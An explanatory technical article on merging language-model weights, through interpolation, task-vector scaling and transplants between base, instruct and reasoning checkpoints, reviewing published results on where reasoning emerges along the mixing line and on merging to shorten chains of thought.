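# Weight interpolation and task-vector transplants between base and reasoning checkpoints

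## What are weight interpolation and task-vector transplants?

Weight interpolation and task-vector transplants make a new neural network by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, with no further training. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what a language model writes. Two models of the same design have the same number of weights in the same places, so a researcher can average their corresponding weights, or subtract one model's weights from the other's and add the difference to a third model. The result is a model of the same size, which may or may not work.

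Researchers first became interested in applying these methods to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, because long chains are slow and expensive. Averaging a reasoning model's weights with those of a terser related model can shorten them. The same arithmetic is also an inexpensive way to study what reasoning training does. Developers usually make a reasoning model by training an existing model further. If half of the resulting change in weights is enough for reasoning, or if the change works in a model that never had the training, that is evidence about whether the training mostly put to use what the earlier model already contained or built something it lacked.

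### Checkpoints, and how a reasoning model comes about

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment in training. Three kinds matter here. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions and answer without a long written chain of thought. A reasoning model, which some papers call a "thinking model", has been trained to write such a chain before answering. The word "base" can be confusing because many papers use it for whatever checkpoint they start from. For example, *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as the "base" for some of its merging methods, although that model can already reason at length when asked to. The pretrained-only model is a separate checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Base.

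Developers train reasoning models in a few ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, which in this case include written-out reasoning. Distillation is SFT on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own reasoning in each attempt at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

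Many pipelines combine these. The one that the Kimi Team (2025) described in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran from pretraining to ordinary SFT on about a million text examples, then to a light round of SFT on a small set of long, verified solutions, and then to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. The team dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the last stage, along with any question whose answer a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, since a lucky guess would earn the same reward as a sound argument. (For free-form answers a trained model, not a simple program, judged whether the answer matched the reference, so "verifiable" is a little generous.)

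How a model was trained to reason may affect what it learned. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after being told to skip straight to the answer, while models trained by SFT complied. So there is no reason to assume that the reasoning change is the same kind of change in every pair of checkpoints.

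### Three operations

θ denotes the full list of a model's weights. θ_B is the checkpoint before reasoning training, θ_R is the reasoning model trained from it, θ_A is a related model that does not reason at length (often an instruct model), and θ_T is a third model with the same architecture. The experimenter chooses the numbers λ and α.

- Interpolation: θ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_R
- Scaling: θ = θ_B + α(θ_R − θ_B)
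- Transplant: θ = θ_T + α(θ_R − θ_B)

The weight difference, or task vector, is θ_R − θ_B. In a transplant, the pair of checkpoints that supplies it is the donor and θ_T is the recipient.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with θ_B = (2, 5) and θ_R = (4, 4). The weight difference is (2, −1). Let the instruct relative be θ_A = (3, 7) and the recipient be θ_T = (1, 6).

| Operation | Calculation | New model |
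|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 × (3, 7) + 0.5 × (4, 4) | (3.5, 5.5) |
| Scaling, α = 0.5 | (2, 5) + 0.5 × (2, −1) | (3, 4.5) |
| Scaling, α = 1 | (2, 5) + (2, −1) | (4, 4), the reasoning model |
| Scaling, α = 1.5 | (2, 5) + 1.5 × (2, −1) | (5, 3.5) |
| Transplant, α = 1 | (1, 6) + (2, −1) | (3, 5) |

When the non-reasoning endpoint is the starting checkpoint (θ_A = θ_B), interpolation is the same as scaling the task vector, with λ equal to α, because (1 − λ)θ_B + λθ_R = θ_B + λ(θ_R − θ_B). Values of λ between 0 and 1 give points between the two models. Values above 1 extrapolate past the reasoning model in the same direction, to weights that no training run produced. Negative values move away from the starting checkpoint in the opposite direction.

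Subtracting a task vector gave one of the early demonstrations that the direction of these vectors corresponds to a specific behavior. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. A random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%. A transplant needs the same control, because any change of that size to the recipient's weights might otherwise explain a gain.

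Often, though, θ_A is not the ancestor of θ_R but a sibling, such as an instruct model that the same developer trained from the same base. Moving towards the reasoning model then does two things at once. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, show this by rewriting the mix around a common reference point θ_0:

(1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_R = θ_0 + λ(θ_R − θ_0) + (1 − λ)(θ_A − θ_0)

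The reference cancels out, so the identity holds for any θ_0, but it is most informative when θ_0 is the shared ancestor. In the toy example, the instruct difference is (1, 2) and the reasoning difference is (2, −1). Adding half of each to (2, 5) gives (3.5, 5.5), as in the table. As the mix moves toward the reasoning checkpoint, it gains reasoning training and loses instruct training at the same rate, so a change in its behaviour could come from either.

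A transplant adds the donor's task vector, θ_R − θ_B, to the recipient's existing weights. It is a test only when the recipient differs from the donor's starting checkpoint, because adding the vector to θ_B at full strength gives θ_R. The usual score is the recovery fraction, which is the recipient's gain divided by the gap between the unmodified recipient and the donor reasoning model. If a recipient goes from 40% to 70% on a test where the donor scores 80%, its recovery fraction is 30/40, or 0.75.

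### What has to match

Entry-by-entry arithmetic requires the models to have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. In practice, they also need the same tokenizer, the fixed scheme that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A model stores a row of weights for each piece. If row 500 represents "cat" in one model and "seven" in another, averaging the two gives a row that doesn't represent any particular piece. The doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) lists merging across architectures and tokenizers among the field's future directions.

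Shared ancestry is the less obvious requirement. Two models can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights can then destroy that function. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In network 1, the neurons multiply x by 1 and −1, and the output adds their results with weights 3 and 5. Network 2 has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1 and its output weights are 5 and 3. The two networks give the same output for every input. Averaging their weights gives a network that multiplies x by 0 in both neurons, so it always outputs zero.

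Crisostomi explains that in a simple layered network, reordering a layer's neurons reorders the rows of its weight matrix, and reordering the columns of the next layer's matrix to match cancels the effect. A layer of d neurons therefore has d! equivalent arrangements, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons, and the numbers for different layers multiply. Two models trained from separate random starts will almost never end up with the same arrangement, though some algorithms try to realign them. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly avoid this problem, which Crisostomi says is partly because pretraining has already fixed which neuron does what. Ilharco and colleagues experimented only with models that shared a pretrained ancestor.

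It can be unclear how published models were trained from one another. Wu and colleagues measured the distances between the weights of four Qwen3-4B checkpoints. The instruct and reasoning models, which were released together, were 0.027 apart, while their distances from the pretrained base were 0.056 and 0.064. The two models probably share some training after pretraining. If so, results from interpolating between them apply only to the part of training where they differ, not to the whole path from a base model to a reasoning model.

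### Loss barriers and connected models

Loss is a number that says how badly a model predicts the text it should produce, so lower is better. To find out whether two models are compatible, researchers compute the loss at points along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the two endpoint losses:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_R) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_R))

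If the endpoint losses are 1.0 and 1.2 and the loss peaks at 1.5 between them, the barrier is 0.4. Two models are linearly mode connected if the line between them has almost no barrier. "Mode" is an older word for a low-loss solution found by training.

This definition of a barrier can mislead when one endpoint is a reasoning model. Crisostomi states it for endpoints with roughly equal loss, but an instruct model and a reasoning model may have very different losses on hard mathematics. Suppose their losses are 2.0 and 1.0, and the loss falls steadily along the path from the first to the second. The highest loss is 2.0, at the instruct end, and the average of the two endpoints is 1.5, so the formula gives a barrier of 0.5 even though the loss never rises. For such pairs, the shape of the loss curve is more informative than the barrier value.

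### Where the methods come from

The term "linear mode connectivity" goes back to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019). *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* studied image classifiers and measured error instead of loss. The researchers trained two copies of a network from the same random starting weights, changing only random details such as the order of the training images, and then mixed their weights. For every network except the smallest, some mixes did no better than random guessing, so sharing starting weights was not enough. The researchers then trained a single network for a while before copying it. The finished copies were connected if the split came after 3% of training for the small ResNet-20, or 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Late-split copies also had less time to drift apart, but on the smaller networks, copies that got a full-length training run after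 the split behaved the same way. Two models therefore seem to need some shared early training.

Ilharco and colleagues used this compatibility to develop a set of methods they named task arithmetic. Adding the weight differences of two specialised image classifiers to their common ancestor gave one model with 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. They also tried analogies, which have the same form as a transplant. They took a model trained to judge sentiment in Amazon reviews and added the difference between a model trained on raw Yelp text and one trained on raw Amazon text. For the mid-sized of their three language models, accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% from training on labelled Yelp reviews. Merging was extended to reasoning models in January 2025, when the Kimi Team reported "simply averaging their weights"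 to combine a long-reasoning model with a shorter-answering one and save tokens. Their final short-answer model scored 60.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against 77.5% for the long-reasoning version, but this score does not measure the effect of averaging, which was one of four shortening methods in their report, because the final model drew on several techniques. Wu and colleagues point out that the Kimi average is interpolation at λ = 0.5, and they also tried other values. Companies have since used merging where training is too expensive. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes merging an e-commerce model into a general long-reasoning one because the developers could not afford long-reasoning training for their own field. They found that the share given to the reasoning model made a large difference.

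### Measuring whether a mix reasons

Language models answer with some randomness, so evaluators sample many answers to each problem. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k sampled answers. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. Evaluators often draw more than k samples and compute the chance that a random k of them would include a correct answer. If c of the n samples are correct, that chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, one correct answer in four samples gives a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6, or 50%. At k = 1, both measures are plain accuracy.

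Mean@k and pass@k can differ at larger k, and the difference helps show what training changed. Suppose a model solves one problem on all four tries and another on one try in four. Its mean@4 is 62.5% and its pass@4 is 100%. If training lifts the second problem to three tries in four, mean@4 rises to 87.5% and pass@4 stays at 100%, because the model has become more reliable on a problem it could already solve sometimes. A rise in pass@k means that the model now solves some problems at least once in k tries that it previously failed on all k.

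Real pairs show some of each. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, Wu and colleagues measured a mean@64 of 46.6% for the Qwen3-4B instruct model and 80.4% for its reasoning counterpart. Pass@64 was 76.7% and 90.0%, or 23 problems against 27. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from how often each model solves a problem, not whether it can solve it at all. A difference of four problems is weak evidence, though, and a model that fails a problem 64 times might still solve it with more attempts.

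Evaluators also count tokens and record the marker rate, the share of responses that contain the special token that ends a reasoning model's chain of thought. The marker rate is easy to compute, but it only measures format, since a model can reason at length without writing the marker or write it after reasoning badly.

### Two readings of reasoning training

One interpretation is that reasoning training mainly redirects shared structure, meaning internal mechanisms the base model already had. The base model's training data includes many worked solutions, including some where the writer spots a mistake and starts again. On this view, the base model can already check a step or try another approach but rarely does so at the right moment, and reasoning training changes when and how often it uses these mechanisms. The other interpretation is that reasoning training builds new structure, meaning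 mechanisms for long, self-correcting reasoning that the base model did not have in any usable form.

Lan and colleagues contrast deep thinking with the skills that task arithmetic treats as "separable and composable" vectors, which can be added to a model or subtracted from it. After examining the weights, they argue that deep thinking instead results from a "global, coordinated adjustment" across the network. The distance between their 4-billion-parameter instruct and reasoning models is 7.9% of the size of the instruct model's weights, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that other researchers had merged successfully. Whether a change is separable or global doesn't determine whether it relies on shared structure or creates new structure. Training could redirect existing mechanisms through small changes across the network, or build a new mechanism in a small part of it.

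If reasoning training mostly redirects mechanisms the starting model already has, mixes should work, since both endpoints contain those mechanisms and mixing only changes how much the model uses them. Adding a modest fraction of the weight difference should already bring out some reasoning. Transplants should succeed in related models that have the mechanisms and fail in those that lack them, such as a checkpoint from much earlier in pretraining. The starting model's pass@k should also be high on the problems that the reasoning model solves.

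If training mostly builds new mechanisms, adding half of the weight difference adds half of a mechanism, which may do nothing. Interpolated models should then perform poorly, or show no reasoning until λ is close to 1. A transplant should be fragile, because the new mechanisms were fitted to the donor's other weights, which differ from the recipient's. The reasoning model should also solve problems that its predecessor fails no matter how many attempts it gets.

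However, several of the likely results, most clearly low barriers, fit both readings. In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, two copies of a ResNet-20 trained separately for the last 97% of training and were still linearly connected at the end, so a lot of learning can happen without creating a loss barrier between two models. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites an earlier theorem that models that cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar, but this does not imply that connected models work alike.

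A successful transplant is ambiguous too. The weight difference might activate something already in the recipient, or it might add a complete new mechanism that works there because donor and recipient inherited the same features from pretraining. An abrupt change along the interpolation line could mean that the last necessary part of a new mechanism is now in place, or that an existing behavior has become more probable than the alternative. A small shift in the weights can change which token the model writes first, and every later token depends on that one. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a transplant can fail when α is too large, when the recipient is too distantly related to the donor, or when the output format breaks but the reasoning is still sound.

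## How do models between the two checkpoints behave?

Mixes of an instruct model and a reasoning model from the same family generally work. In the Qwen3 pairs that two groups tested in autumn 2025, no ratio produced a broken model, and some mixes matched the reasoning model's accuracy with shorter answers. The behaviour changes unevenly. On hard mathematics, accuracy starts to rise first, then the thinking marker appears over a fairly narrow range of λ, and most of the increase in answer length comes last. Mixes of a pretrained base model and a reasoning model are less dependable, and at small sizes they can fail badly.

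### From an instruct model to a reasoning model

Wu and colleagues mixed two 4-billion-parameter models that Alibaba released as a pair, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They tested the mixes on the 2025 AIME, on GPQA-Diamond (198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts) and on IFEval (about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit). They sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and eight to each question on the other two. These are the AIME results:

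| λ | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Average tokens | Marker rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct) | 46.6% | 76.7% | 15,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 86.7% | 16,794 | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 90.0% | 12,448 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 90.0% | 11,189 | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 90.0% | 12,681 | 100.0% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 93.3% | 17,574 | 99.9% |
| 1 (reasoning) | 80.4% | 90.0% | 22,813 | 99.9% |

Wu and colleagues divide the interpolation line into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the marker is almost absent and pass@64 rises faster than mean@64. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in all of them. Mean@64 rises by 15 points while pass@64 stays at 90.0%, so the model becomes more reliable without solving more problems within 64 attempts. Above 0.6, the answers get much longer. Mean@64 on the AIME still rises by 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8, although Wu and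 colleagues describe the accuracy gains in this last stage as slight. Their description does fit GPQA and IFEval.

The first stage is the most relevant to what reasoning training does. At λ = 0.2, pass@64 is already 86.7% (26 problems, compared with 23 for the instruct model), and no response contains the marker yet. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning training produces a mechanism that works only when complete.

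Besides the small number of problems, the sampling settings are a reason to be careful with that result. Wu and colleagues sampled from the instruct model at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, but from all the mixes at 0.6 and 0.95. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the given value.) A higher top-p gives more varied answers, which can raise pass@64 by itself, though the lower temperature works against this. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, worked with the same Qwen3-4B family and used the same settings for every model. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks still rose from 78.4% to 81.0% at λ = 0.3, with a marker rate of zero. They didn't report pass@k. The early gain in average accuracy is therefore probably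 real, but the gain in the number of solvable problems is less certain.

The other reason is that this instruct model already writes out many steps on hard problems. Its AIME answers average 15,097 tokens, about two thirds of the reasoning model's length. Moving its weights slightly towards the reasoning model could be strengthening a behaviour that earlier post-training put in place.

On GPQA, the instruct model's answers are short, averaging 570 tokens, and its accuracy is 41.3%. At λ = 0.4, the average answer is ten times longer and accuracy is 61.3%, which closes 82% of the gap to the reasoning model's 65.8%. Only 4.0% of those responses contain the marker, so most of the accuracy gain on this benchmark appears at a lower λ than the reasoning format does.

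The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B pair shows this even more clearly. The marker appears later, between about λ = 0.5 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, no AIME response contains it, but mean@64 is 73.6%, halfway between the instruct model's 62.0% and the reasoning model's 85.0%. On GPQA, the same mix scores 69.8%, slightly above the reasoning model's 69.1%, with a marker rate of 1.5%. AIME accuracy falls to 69.4% at λ = 0.55 before climbing again.

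Wu and colleagues also mixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same architecture that DeepSeek trained by distillation from its large reasoning model R1. The same three stages appeared, with the middle one running from 0.4 to 0.8. These two models come from different developers, and the reasoning model was trained with a different recipe from Qwen3's, so the pattern is not specific to how Alibaba made the Qwen3 models.

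### Reasoning text with the wrong marker

One printed example shows what can happen just before the marker that closes the chain of thought appears. An IFEval prompt asks whether the model considers itself smart and tells it to reply with one of three phrases. The instruct model replies "My answer is maybe" and stops. The mix at λ = 0.4 first writes a long paragraph of deliberation, much like the reasoning model's, considering "yes", "no" and "maybe" in turn. It then emits the special token that opens a call to an external tool instead of the closing marker, and gives the same answer as the instruct model.

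The response contains reasoning and moves to the answer in the right place, but it marks the transition with the wrong symbol, so a marker count records it as having no reasoning. The sudden rise in the marker rate between 0.4 and 0.6 may therefore be partly a change in which symbol the models use.

The missing marker can also distort other scores. Evaluators normally use it to separate the chain of thought from the answer and check only the answer. Without it, they may check the whole response. If the task requires a one-phrase reply, a correct answer then fails because the chain of thought comes before it.

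IFEval scores dip midway between the two checkpoints, which fits this account. Mean@8 falls from 83.5% for the instruct model to 70.2% at λ = 0.4 and 68.8% at 0.5, then jumps to 85.9% at 0.6, where nearly every response has the marker. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer. That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the reasoning model also writes long responses and scores 86.6%. Length seems to lower scores mainly when nothing separates the reasoning from the answer.

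In their other, more elaborate merges of the same two models, scores also rose with the marker rate. Merges with marker rates of 8%, 22%, 52% and 77% on IFEval scored 39%, 57%, 63% and 76%. The simple mix at λ = 0.2 is an exception, with no markers and a score of 79.7%, presumably because it still answers most prompts directly. At λ = 0.5, pass@8 is 93.0%, higher than the instruct model's 89.5%, so the mix can follow nearly all the instructions in at least one of eight tries. Sampling settings don't explain the dip either. Wu and colleagues tried twelve combinations of temperature and top-p at λ = 0.4, and the score stayed between 69.7% and 71.3%.

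Some of the loss in instruction following may still be real. Average response length on IFEval reaches 6,492 tokens at λ = 0.4, three times the reasoning model's average, which suggests that some responses ramble or never finish. Rescoring the same responses with the reasoning removed would show how much of the dip is an artefact. Lan and colleagues found a similar problem in creative writing, where scores fell at some ratios. After reading the outputs, they attributed the decline mostly to mixed formatting rather than worse prose, and they also found stray reasoning tags.

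### Where the jump lies

Lan and colleagues used the same two Qwen3 pairs and added two mathematics contests, the 2024 AIME and the harder 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They found that accuracy and token use changed slowly at low λ and then rose quickly, typically between 0.6 and 0.7. They retested that interval in steps of 0.01, repeating each experiment 20 times. With the 30B pair, the main gain came between 0.60 and 0.63 on the 2024 AIME and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the 2025 AIME. On HMMT, significant improvement began only around 0.69. The contests improved in a similar order with the 4B pair.

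The two papers' results agree fairly well for the 30B pair. In Wu and colleagues' AIME results, the marker rate rises from 1.5% at λ = 0.55 to 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8, about where Lan and colleagues saw accuracy jump. The results differ for the 4B pair, where Wu and colleagues put the transition at 0.4 to 0.6.

Much of that difference comes from what each group measured. Wu and colleagues located their middle stage by the marker, while Lan and colleagues used accuracy and tokens. For the 4B pair, the marker becomes common near λ = 0.5, and the answers lengthen at higher λ. Answer length on the AIME barely changes between λ = 0.4 and 0.6, then grows by 39% between 0.6 and 0.8. Yang and colleagues found the same order in a separate run on the 4B pair. On the 2025 AIME, their marker rate is 54% at λ = 0.5, close to Wu and colleagues' 60%, and average length rises from 10,533 tokens at 0.5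 to 16,086 at 0.7.

The accuracy results are harder to reconcile. In Wu and colleagues' sweep, the 4B mixes gain more between 0.4 and 0.6 than between 0.6 and 0.8, and Yang and colleagues measured a rise of 14 points between 0.3 and 0.5 and 9 points between 0.5 and 0.7. Neither set of results has the gain concentrated above 0.6. Lan and colleagues' fine sweep covered only 0.6 to 0.7, so it could not detect an equally steep rise at lower values. Differences in the test setup may explain the remaining disagreement. The unmodified instruct model averages 15,097 tokens on the 2025 AIME in one paper and 8,384 in another, despite identical weights and problems, and a different limit on answer length could shift the whole accuracy curve.

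The later onset on harder problems does show up in independent data. At λ = 0.5, Yang and colleagues' 4B mix produced the marker in 83% of its responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in 72% on the harder MATH-500, and in about half on the two AIME sets. There is no single ratio at which this model turns into a reasoning model. It depends on the question. (Part of the effect may be mundane, since a long response has more chances to hit the length limit before it reaches the closing marker.)

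The sharpest switch anyone has measured is in a much larger pair. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) mixed DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3-0324, which does not write a marked chain of thought, with R1, which does. Mixes with an R1 share below 0.504 generally left out the closing marker, and those at or above it usually wrote it. Token use also rose steeply near an even mix. Klagges and colleagues reported that general ability improved smoothly as the R1 share grew, but they measured it by averaging the 2024 AIME with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and that average could hide a jump in either score. They also forced every response to begin with the opening marker, so they tested whether a mix would close a block of reasoning, not whether it would start one unprompted.

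### Mixes that match the reasoning model with fewer tokens

Some mixes do better than the reasoning model. Lan and colleagues found higher accuracy and lower token use at λ = 0.8 for the 4B pair and 0.7 for the 30B pair. Wu and colleagues' figures support the token savings more strongly than the accuracy gains. Their 4B mix at λ = 0.8 scores 80.5% on the AIME, nearly the same as the reasoning model's 80.4%, with 23% fewer tokens. Their 30B mix at 0.9 scores 86.0%, against 85.0% for the reasoning model, with 8% fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues' 4B mix at 0.7 averages 89.9% over five benchmarks, against the reasoning model's 88.2%, with 27% fewer tokens.

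All three groups found that they could move the reasoning model's weights some distance back towards the instruct model's without losing accuracy on these tests. The last part of the weight difference mostly makes the answers longer. If we treat the weight difference as a record of what reasoning training taught, some of what it taught seems to be verbosity.

Wu and colleagues also report that plain interpolation beat several more complicated merging methods, scoring 80.5% on the AIME against 69.6% for the best alternative. The comparison was not quite fair, because they tried many values of λ for interpolation but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. When Lan and colleagues varied the strength of every method, most gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and length. So did three arbitrary recipes they made up to test how robust merging is, which suggests that the mixing ratio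 matters more than the merging method.

### A pretrained base at the other end

Mixing a reasoning model with a pretrained base tests what post-training added more directly than the Qwen3 mixes above do. Wu and colleagues did this at one ratio, λ = 0.8, by replacing the instruct model with Qwen3-4B-Base. Every response still had the marker, and pass@64 on the AIME was unchanged at 93.3% (28 of 30 problems). But the mix solved problems less reliably, with mean@64 falling from 80.5% to 67.7%. GPQA accuracy also fell, from 66.2% to 62.3%.

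Distance alone doesn't explain the loss from mixing in the base, even though the base lies further away in weight space and a 20% step towards it is therefore larger. Wu and colleagues also tried the hybrid Qwen3-4B, which can either reason or answer directly. It lies almost exactly as far from the reasoning model as the base does (0.0633 against 0.0638 on their measure), yet the mix with it scored 81.9%, the best of the three. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because the base lacks training in instruction following. But the hybrid has also had reasoning training, so the result can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

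Seeing how reasoning emerges between a base model and a reasoning model takes more than one ratio near the reasoning end. Yang and colleagues tested a fuller range of ratios on another pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation. Their results label the first model "Instruct". λ is the fraction of the weight change from distillation that the mixed model includes.

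| λ | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 marker rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 55.3% | 1,007 | 52.0% | 20.0% | 1,470 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 85.5% | 379 | 76.8% | 23.3% | 3,459 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 617 | 83.6% | 20.0% | 15,330 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 91.2% | 902 | 88.2% | 36.7% | 18,693 | 50% |
| 1 (reasoning) | 89.6% | 1,886 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 17,887 | 100% |

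Adding three tenths of the weight difference to the base model produces most of the improvement on easy problems, raising GSM8K accuracy by 30 points. Answers also shorten from 1,007 tokens to 379, so the mixed model is probably not reasoning at length. A pretrained model often fails such problems by continuing to write after the answer or by putting the answer in the wrong form, and a little distillation may be enough to fix that. The gain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the base model could already reason and needed only a small change to do so.

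On the AIME, where long reasoning matters more, response length instead rises before accuracy. At λ = 0.5 the average response is ten times longer than the base model's, but accuracy is no higher until λ reaches 0.7. Half of the weight difference thus made the model's answers as long as a reasoning model's but no more accurate than the base model's, which is closer to what one would expect if something still had to be completed. The AIME has only 30 problems and Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each, so a difference of three points between neighbouring rows means little, but the rise from 20.0% at λ = 0.5 to 36.7% at 0.7 is harder to dismiss.

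### Merging to shorten reasoning

Most work on mixing base models with distilled models aims to shorten the reasoning model's answers while keeping its accuracy, a goal known as "long-to-short" reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey, reports that merging cut the average response length by up to 55% while preserving quality in an early comparison of methods.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models*, tested this at four model sizes by mixing Qwen2.5 models with their R1-distilled versions. Their method, ACM, gives each layer a different λ. To set these values, they run both models on a small set of worked problems and measure how much each layer's activity in one model reveals about the same layer's activity in the other. The more the two overlap, the smaller the share of the reasoning model's change that layer gets. The table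 below gives average accuracy, with the change in response length relative to the reasoning model in brackets.

| Size | Base | Reasoning model | Plain average (λ = 0.5) | Uniform λ = 0.7 | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.3% | 41.0% | 9.5% (−24%) | 37.6% (−69%) | 43.3% (−74%) |
| 7B | 32.8% | 54.5% | 48.6% (−35%) | 53.5% (−49%) | 55.8% (−55%) |
| 14B | 48.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% (+3%) | 69.1% (−11%) | 73.3% (−3%) |
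| 32B | 51.5% | 81.6% | not reported | 76.9% (−17%) | 77.4% (−20%) |

The benchmarks differ between sizes, so figures can be compared only within a row. (The ACM figures for the two smaller sizes also include a step that discards the smallest weight changes.) At 7B, merging roughly halves the length of the answers with little loss of accuracy. Yao and colleagues report a gain of 1.3 points over the reasoning model, but all of it comes from solving three more problems on the 2024 AIME. On the other five benchmarks together, the merged model is slightly worse. At 14B and 32B, the trade-off between accuracy and answer length is worse. Zhu and Li describe the same difficulty in earlier merging work.

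The plain average at 1.5B is the clearest failure among these mixes. Its accuracy of 9.5% is far below both endpoints. On GSM8K the base scores 75.9% and the reasoning model 76.6%, and the model halfway between them scores 26.6%. Its answers there are longer than the reasoning model's. Yao and colleagues searched the responses for phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" and found them in 774 of 1,319. The mix had kept the language of self-correction and lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic. (The counts are not entirely reliable, since a companion table for the 14B models lists 572 such responses to 500 problems.)

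Both endpoints could solve the problems on which the halfway model collapsed, so interference between the two sets of weights can destroy even skills that both models share. A collapse in a mixed model therefore doesn't show that reasoning training built something new.

Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, offers a partial theory of why mixes depart from a simple blend of their endpoints. Let f be the model's output, θ₀ the base's weights, δ the weight difference and α its share in the mix. If behaviour blended evenly, the output would be (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₀ + δ). Xia shows that the actual output can differ from this by at most

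½ α(1 − α) ‖δ‖² M

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the weight difference and M is the greatest curvature of f along the line. The bound is zero at the endpoints, largest in the middle, and grows with the square of the distance between the models. It only says how bad things could get, though. The factor ½α(1 − α) is 0.125 at α = 0.5 and 0.105 at 0.7, almost the same, while accuracy at 1.5B went from 9.5% to 37.6% between those two ratios.

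Xia uses an estimate of this bound to set λ for each layer. At 1.5B, it reports 47.3%, four points better than ACM, with answers averaging 411 tokens. The base model's answers average 643 tokens, so the merged model did not acquire the reasoning model's long reasoning. At 7B, Xia's method beat ACM on MATH-500 by 90.2% to 84.0% but solved fewer AIME problems.

The latest paper, Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), reports that its best 1.5B merge scores 48.8%, against 47.3% for the reasoning model, with 60% fewer tokens. The abstract cites reductions of up to 93.1%, far more than the 1.5B results show. Progress across these papers is hard to judge because the same unmodified 1.5B reasoning model scores 41.0% in Yao and colleagues' tests and 47.3% in Yu and colleagues', a bigger difference than any of the claimed improvements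 over ACM. The theories also conflict. Yu and colleagues, like Xia, rank layers by curvature times the squared size of the weight change, but they give the highest-ranked layers the largest share of the reasoning model while Xia gives them the smallest, and both report better results than ACM.

### A different ratio for each question

Since easy questions need less reasoning than hard ones, a single λ is always a compromise. Yang and colleagues therefore choose it separately for each query and build the mix on the spot. One version of their method needs no training. It asks both endpoint models for an immediate answer and records how confident each is, as a number between 0 and 1. With confidences C_I for the instruct model and C_T for the reasoning model, it computes

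S = 1 − (C_I + C_T)/2 + |C_I − C_T|

and converts S to λ with an S-shaped function, λ = 1/(1 + e^(−(S − 0.3)/0.3)). If the two confidences are 0.90 and 0.95, S is 0.125 and λ is 0.36. If they are 0.5 and 0.7, S is 0.6 and λ is 0.73. Low confidence and disagreement both push the mix towards the reasoning model. The other version trains a small model to compare values of λ for a given question, preferring the more accurate one and, when accuracy is about equal, the cheaper one.

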